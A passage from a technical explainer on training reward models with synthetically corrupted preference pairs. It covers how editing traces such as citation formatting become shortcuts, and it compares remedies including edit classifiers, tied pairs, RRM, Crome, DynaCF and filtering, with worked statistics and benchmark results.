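Kamath and colleagues argue that sensitivity to one type of altered caption spreads to others, but their averages are mixed. Models fine-tuned on replacements were slightly more brittle than CLIP on swaps (23.2% against 21.7%), while those fine-tuned on swaps were less brittle than CLIP on replacements (20.7% against 23.2%).

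A reward model that scores well on a new editor's work may still rely on a trace, because two language models may share habits such as a lower density of content words. If it scores poorly, the reason may be only that the new editor invents more plausible works. Giving both editing models the same list of invented works to insert would remove most of that difference in plausibility.

### Comparing the reward model with an edit classifier

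Developers can train a classifier to recognise edited answers and check whether it makes the same choices as the reward model. They train it on clean answers with and without harmless edits, because a classifier trained on the corrupted pairs might learn to detect fabrication. For each held-out corrupted pair, the classifier then marks the answer that looks more heavily edited as worse.

If the classifier is right in 98% of pairs, the trace alone could explain the reward model's accuracy, but as with a blind baseline, that doesn't prove that the reward model uses the trace. The pairs the classifier gets wrong are better evidence. Out of 1,000 pairs, there would be about 20 of these. A reward model that follows the trace would also get all 20 wrong, while one that detects fabrication should get nearly all of them right, and that difference is large enough to detect even with 20 pairs.

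For a fair comparison, the classifier should start from the same pretrained model as the reward model. OpenAI did not compare the errors of its CriticGPT edit classifiers with the reward model's.

A more direct test of what the reward model uses is to remove information from its input. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting the problem statement hardly changed the scores for solutions, whereas altering the numbers or disrupting the reasoning changed them considerably. For citations, the developers could have the reward model score the placeholder versions made for the blind baseline. A model that detects fabrication would then have no basis for marking down the edited answer, but one that follows the trace would mark it down as before. However, the placeholders are unusual text and might themselves affect the scores.

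### Labelling the policy's own answers

The previous tests help developers find the cause of a failure, but labelling the policy's answers lets them measure the failure that matters in use. They sample pairs of answers to the same prompts, look up every citation, and keep the pairs in which exactly one answer contains a fabrication. If 20% of the policy's answers contain a fabrication, independently of each other, 32% of random pairs will qualify, so collecting 300 such pairs would require checking about 940.

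Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for scores that are either right or wrong. If the reward model ranks 70% of the 300 pairs correctly, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{300}} \approx 0.026$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, on either side. An interval from 65% to 75% excludes both chance accuracy and the 98% that the reward model achieved on held-out pairs.

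The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If 100 prompts supply three pairs each, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the margin grows to about 7 points. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

The developers can check whether the corrupted responses helped by training one reward model with them and one without, then testing both on the same 300 pairs. Suppose only the first model is right on 40 pairs, and only the second on 20. The first is then 6.7 points more accurate, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Treating the two results as separate samples would widen the margin to about 7.5 points, too wide to detect the improvement.

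A reward model may score 70% because it relies on the trace, or because the policy's fabrications are more plausible than the editing model's and even a reward model that had learned the defect would miss many of them. If it has learned the defect, harmless edits should leave its scores almost unchanged, and it should score a repaired answer higher than the original whenever it recognises the original fabrication. If it lowers its scores after both harmless edits and repairs, it more likely relies on the trace. The developers also need to label a new sample once training has changed how the policy fabricates, because the labels describe only the policy that produced the answers.

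## Which ways of building pairs remove or balance the trace?

A reward model can use an editing trace to lower its loss only if the trace appears more often on one side of the pairs than on the other. In the worked example, the best weight for the brackets is 3.89, but that weight would be zero if the brackets appeared in the better response as often as in the worse one.

### Editing both responses

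The simplest way to balance the trace is to put it in both responses. For the citation data, the developers would make two copies of each clean answer. The editing model would add a genuine citation to one copy and a fabricated one to the other, in its usual format both times.

The balance doesn't have to be perfect. If brackets appear in 98% of the fabricated citations and 95% of the genuine ones, the two responses have the same format in 93% of pairs. A reward model that used only the brackets, and guessed when the formats matched, would be right 51.5% of the time.

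Chi and Wang's logic data is partly balanced in this way, because one language model turned both the correct and the corrupted arguments into prose. For several of the edits in IsoVRBench, the same generator makes both videos, but only one is edited.

Editing both responses takes roughly twice as much editing, and someone has to supply genuine citations that fit. The two responses are also edited under different instructions. An editing model may write more vaguely when it invents a finding than when it reports a real one, and that difference would still distinguish the worse response from the better one.

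### Answers to other questions

The Self-Taught Evaluator described earlier uses good answers to a slightly altered question as its worse answers. The model is never told to make an error, so these answers can't contain traces of deliberate damage. The two answers in a pair differ in subject, but that difference is the defect a judge of relevance should detect.

The same data would teach a reward model little about fabricated citations, because an honest answer about thawing bread is still honest. To cover citations, developers could alter the question so that the policy itself tends to fabricate them, for example by asking for three named trials on a subject that has none. They would then look up the citations and pair the answer with an honest reply to the same request.

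Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) build extra pairs without any new text in *RRM*. For each prompt, they borrow both answers from each of two other prompts, chosen at random. The prompt's own two answers and the four borrowed ones make 14 new pairs. In eight of these, one of the prompt's own answers beats a borrowed one, and in the other six, two borrowed answers tie. To label the pairs this way, they assume that even the worse of the prompt's own answers is acceptable.

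If the developers did this with the citation data, half of the answers in the pool would have brackets. In four of the eight pairs that have a winner, only one answer would have brackets, and that answer would win in two of the four. Only one answer would have brackets in four of the six ties, too. All of these pairs would be evidence that brackets don't matter.

The risk is that topic alone explains all 14 labels. A reward model can learn to score by topic first, and to use the brackets only when both answers are on topic, as in the original pair. Once it has learned the topic cue, the eight pairs with a winner contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

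Liu and colleagues used this method to raise a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. The model was pairwise, meaning it reads both answers together and picks the better one. They also trained policies by direct preference optimisation, using either the original reward model or the new one to choose the better responses. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of chatbots, the policy's length-corrected win rate was 33.5% with the original reward model and 52.5% with the new one.

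Srivastava and colleagues trained their own version of RRM and found a smaller gain, from 81.2% to 82.5%. Most of it came from the Chat-Hard category, where accuracy rose from 63.6% to 71.1%, while accuracy on safety fell from 77.5% to 74.7%. Many of the worse responses in Chat-Hard are polished answers to a slightly different request, so a reward model that has learned to check the topic should do well there.

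### Crome: edits in both directions

Crome, the method behind the theorem discussed earlier, combines edited responses with borrowed questions. Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and expanded them as follows:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question and its two answers, and names five attributes that matter for that question, such as accuracy or clarity.
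2. It rewrites the better answer five times, making one attribute worse each time, and the worse answer five times, making one attribute better each time. Each rewrite forms a pair with its own original.
3. A language model checks that the intended attribute has changed noticeably and that nothing else has.
4. The researchers attach pairs of answers, edited or not, to an unrelated question and label them as ties.
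5. A reward model trained only on the original pairs scores the new ones, and the researchers discard those it already handles well.

Step 2 balances any trace that all of Gemini's edits share. With equal numbers of degraded and improved answers, the trace marks the worse response half the time, so its best weight is zero. With two degraded answers for every improved one, the trace in the worked example would mark the worse response in 66% of pairs, and its best weight would be 0.66, below the defect cue's 0.85.

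This doesn't remove traces that appear in only one direction. Srivastava and colleagues print an answer about global warming that Gemini made less accurate. The degraded version claims that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" and that cleared land "becomes smoother, which leads to more warming". It passed the check, which favours errors like these because it rejects subtle changes. A reward model could learn to penalise such odd claims and still miss the plausible errors that a policy makes.

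The loss adds a term for ties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair, then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

with $\lambda = 1$. (The published formula has a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward large gaps between tied answers. The plus sign here matches the stated purpose.) A tie contributes 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.97 when they differ by 3.89.

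The filter keeps a pair only if $|p - y| > 0.2$, where $p$ is the first reward model's probability that one of the two responses is better, and $y$ is the label (1, 0, or 0.5 for a tie). It reduces the combined new and original pairs from about 21 times the size of the original data to about 3.5 times.

This filter doesn't target editing traces. The first reward model never trained on edited answers, so it could not have learned Gemini's traces, and its mistakes don't show which pairs contain them. Filtering could even make a trace more useful to a model trained on the remaining pairs, because ordinary cues don't identify the better answer in those pairs. It could also upset the balance between degraded and improved answers if one kind is easier to judge than the other.

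### Which ties act on the trace?

Suppose the reward model in the worked example adds up its two cues, and the developers add two tie pairs for every corrupted pair. The best weights then depend on how the developers make the ties.

| Training data | Trace weight | Defect weight |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pairs only | 3.89 | 0.85 |
| With ties under an unrelated question | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| With ties from harmless edits, same question | 0.60 | 0.67 |

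When the question is unrelated, a fabricated citation and the brackets around it are both irrelevant, so the ties reduce both weights and the trace's weight remains much larger than the defect's. A harmless edit leaves the trace but no defect, so its ties reduce only the trace's weight, and the defect's weight ends up slightly larger.

A real reward model also reads the question, so it can ignore both cues when the answers are irrelevant and use them at full strength when the answers are relevant. This rule fits every label, but the model still follows the trace on the policy's answers, which are nearly always relevant. Networks tend to learn simpler rules first, and this rule is more complicated than penalising brackets everywhere, so ties under unrelated questions may still delay learning of the trace, though they can't rule it out.

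Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that keep the original question. Gemini rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style, and the two are labeled a tie. For edited data, they describe a variant in which the language model repairs a degraded answer, and the repaired version ties with the original. The repaired answer has been through the editing model twice, so this pair would teach a reward model to ignore the traces of editing. However, the tie label can be wrong, because the researchers noticed that the rewritten content didn't always match. Labeling unequal answers a tie teaches the reward model to ignore a real difference.

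### What Crome achieved

The table gives the accuracy of pairwise reward models that Srivastava and colleagues built from Gemma-2-9B.

| Test | Plain training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Judged only on the held-out pairs, RRM was the best method and Crome the worst. But on reWordBench, the set of transformed inputs described earlier, Crome beat plain training by almost 13 points. Reward models that score each answer separately showed the same pattern, with 74.0% against 74.6% on held-out pairs and 69.8% against 61.5% on reWordBench.

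Crome's gain on reWordBench is uneven. It beat RRM on 21 of the 23 transformations that the researchers rebuilt, but three jailbreak prompts account for more than half of the average improvement. When the researchers appended the losing program to the winning one and vice versa, Crome did 31 points worse than RRM. On RewardBench 2, Crome had the highest overall accuracy of the three methods, at 63.6%, but it scored 61.7% on maths, below the 63.9% from plain training.

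Crome also relied less on length, a well-known shortcut. On 761 RewardBench pairs where the correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter, plain training reached 63.5% accuracy, RRM 67.7% and Crome 83.2%.

In another experiment, the researchers edited answers along five superficial attributes, including emoji use and formatting, instead of the ones that matter for quality. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 4.6 points lower than with Crome. Crome's full gain therefore depended on the choice of attributes, not just on adding edited text.

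**None of these tests measures reliance on Gemini's editing traces.** The benchmarks don't pair Gemini's damaged answers with their originals, so recognising Gemini's edits would not have helped. The gains show that the reward model learned a good deal about quality, but the main experiments don't test whether it would also mark down an answer that Gemini had edited harmlessly.

### Did the ties help?

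The paper compares Crome with versions that use other ties or none. According to the text, every version with ties beat the edits alone, but the chart labels contradict this when read in the order of the legend. The table shows each version's gain or loss relative to RRM, in percentage points.

| Ties added to the edits | RewardBench | Chat-Hard only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
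| Unrelated question (Crome) | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrases | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Matched content | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated question and matched content | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

Without ties, the edits came third of five on RewardBench and fourth on reWordBench. Their clearest weakness was Chat-Hard, one of the four categories that RewardBench averages. Adding ties under unrelated questions raised the RewardBench average, and the improvement in Chat-Hard accounts for all of that gain. This fits the earlier calculation, in which such ties teach a reward model about relevance but do little to separate a trace from a defect. Ties with matched content, which keep the original question, did best on reWordBench.

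Even with tied pairs in its training data, Crome sometimes trailed RRM on Chat-Hard. It was 3.3 points behind with a Gemma-2-9B model that scored answers separately, and 3.1 points behind with a pairwise model built from Qwen2.5-7B. It led by 4 to 6 points with the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

### Selecting answers with Crome

To test best-of-$n$ selection, Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B answer the 2,985 RewardBench prompts and used GPT-4 to compare the answers that Crome and RRM selected. With 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, and called the rest ties. With four answers, the figures were 28% and 14%. Excluding ties, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons in both settings, so its advantage stayed about the same when there were more answers to choose from.

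However, on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose with $n$ for every reward model. It rose less with Crome (from 32.2% at $n=2$ to 39.4% at $n=32$) than with plain training (from 32.8% to 42.1%). The researchers didn't link the harmful answers to any particular feature, so we can't attribute the rise to editing traces.

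Generating 600,000 edited answers cost about $120 in output tokens, compared with about $300 for training RRM. With 50% more data, RRM's accuracy on RewardBench stayed at about 82.5%, while Crome reached 86.0% with a third less data than usual.

### Penalising a style by editing one side

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests training pairs in which only the worse response is edited. It targets five habits of style: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each habit, the researchers took preference pairs in which neither response showed it and had GPT-4o add it to the worse response. They then fine-tuned existing reward models to prefer the unedited, better response, mixing in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

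These labels should be reliable, since the edited response had already lost before GPT-4o changed it. But GPT-4o's style appears only in the losing responses, so a reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's rewriting in general.

The evaluation guards against this fairly well because it uses the double rewrite from RATE, which passes both responses in a test pair through GPT-4o. A reward model that had learned only to penalise GPT-4o's general style would gain nothing. A model could still gain by penalising phrasing that GPT-4o uses only when adding jargon or vagueness, because that phrasing appears in both the training and the test edits.

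On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. Their accuracy on RewardBench changed little.

| Habit | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* attributes the two increases to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and chose lists about as often. Fine-tuning lowered both rates. In the original data, when only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, so training the reward models to treat lists as a defect went against most of those choices. A penalty on GPT-4o's style couldn't easily have caused the increases, since both test responses had that style.

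### Reducing the weight of suspicious pairs

*DynaCF* leaves the pairs as they are and changes how much each one counts. Before training, a program makes harmless variants of the better response, for example by removing headings, cutting repetition or toning down confident wording. During training, the current reward model scores these variants. If $m$ is the original gap between the two responses and $m_k$ is the gap with variant $k$, the pair's sensitivity and weight are

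$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0], \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where $K$ is the number of variants and $\mu$ sets the extra penalty for a reversed preference. A pair counts less if harmless changes alter its gap, but never less than a tenth as much as usual.

This method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 69.0% to 73.1% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style and substance separately. On the hardest part, where style favours the worse response, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is still no better than guessing. The larger Qwen3-8B improved from 72.2% to 74.2% overall. Training took about 12% more computation.

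When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy fell to 66.4%, lower than with no weighting. The reward model had not yet learned its shortcuts, so the researchers could not use its scores to find the pairs that encouraged those shortcuts. Accuracy on RM-Bench was 71.8% to 72.6% when they added the variants as extra preference pairs, slightly lower than when they used the variants only for measurement.

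The published version would miss the trace in the citation data because it changes only the better response, and the brackets are in the worse one. The developers would have to add a rule that moves a bracketed citation into the sentence. With the trace weight at 3.89, that change would shift the gap enough to cut the pair's weight to 0.1.

If every pair came from the same editing model, they would all lose weight together and the trace would still predict the label equally well. The method needs natural pairs to be useful here. In a dataset with one natural pair for every nine corrupted ones, cutting each corrupted pair's weight to a tenth would give the natural pairs slightly more than half of the total weight.

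### Discarding pairs that the trace solves

Developers can also use an edit classifier, like the one proposed earlier for testing, to clean the training data. Deleting every pair it gets right would be a mistake, however. If brackets mark the worse response in 98% of 10,000 pairs, this would leave only the 200 pairs in which they mark the better one, and the reward model would learn to reward brackets.

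The developers can balance the trace by keeping those 200 pairs and a random 200 of the other 9,800. If the trace marks the worse response in a share $p$ of pairs, balancing keeps a fraction $2(1-p)$ of the data, which is 4% here and would be 40% if $p$ were 80%. Filtering is therefore practical for weak traces but very wasteful for strong ones.

Filtering with a classifier removes only what the classifier detects, just as SugarCrepe's balancing removed only what two text-only models could detect. If the classifier has learned to recognise the defect, filtering will also discard the clearest examples of it.

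### Other editors, or no editing at all

Using several editing models makes each trace rarer but no less reliable. If ten editors each used a different citation format, each format would still mark the worse response in 98% of the pairs where it appeared, and its best weight would still be 3.89. But the weight would grow more slowly, because its initial gradient would be 0.048 instead of 0.48. That is well below the defect cue's 0.20, so a reward model trained briefly would learn the defect first. Having every editor also make harmless edits to better responses would work better, because an editor's style would no longer predict the label.

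Srivastava and colleagues repeated Crome with Gemma-3-27B instead of Gemini as the editor. Accuracy was 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench, lower than with Gemini but higher than RRM's. The method therefore doesn't depend on one editor. They didn't combine edits from the two models, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether mixing editors helps.

Failures sampled from the policy have no editing trace, and they are the faults the reward model will have to score in use. They are hard to label, because checking by hand is slow and a language model's labels may be too poor to help, as GPT-4o's were in OS-Oracle. The bug detectors did best with a few hundred real bugs at the end of training, and a small set of labelled failures may also be most useful then. Pairs built from sampled failures can still contain shortcuts, for instance if the policy writes longer answers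 when it fabricates.

A more radical option is to edit embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text internally. Developers could compute the average difference in embeddings from honest to fabricated answers, add it to the embeddings of other honest answers, and train the reward model's final layer on the results. This takes little effort and leaves no odd wording, because nobody writes any text. But the average difference includes any trace in the pairs used to compute it, and the new embeddings could have statistical oddities of their own. Developers also can't read an embedding to check whether it represents a fabricated citation.

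### Comparing the remedies

The entries for remaining traces are mostly inferences from how each method works, since the experiments measured accuracy on benchmarks or agreement with people.

| Remedy | Cost | Reliability of labels | Trace that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit both responses | Two edits per pair | High if the harmless edit is truly harmless | Wording specific to damaging edits |
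| Degrade some responses and improve others | One edit per pair, plus checks | Fairly high | Wording specific to each direction |
| Ties under an unrelated question | Very low | High | The whole trace, on relevant answers |
| Ties from harmless edits or repairs | At least one edit per tie | Lower, since the edit may change quality | Wording specific to damaging edits |
| Answers to other prompts (RRM) | Very low | High | The trace between two relevant answers; topic becomes an easy cue |
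| Answers to altered prompts | One new question and answer per pair | Fairly high | None from damage; differences in subject |
| Several editing models | Slightly more than one editor | Same as with one editor | Habits the editors share |
| Lower weights for sensitive pairs (DynaCF) | About 12% more computation | Unchanged | Any trace the harmless changes don't affect |
| Filtering with an edit classifier | 96% of the pairs for a 98% trace | Unchanged | Any trace the classifier misses |
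| Labelled failures from the policy | High, because someone must check each answer | Depends on the checker | None from editing; the policy's own habits |
| Synthesis in embedding space | Low | Hard to verify | Traces copied from the source pairs |
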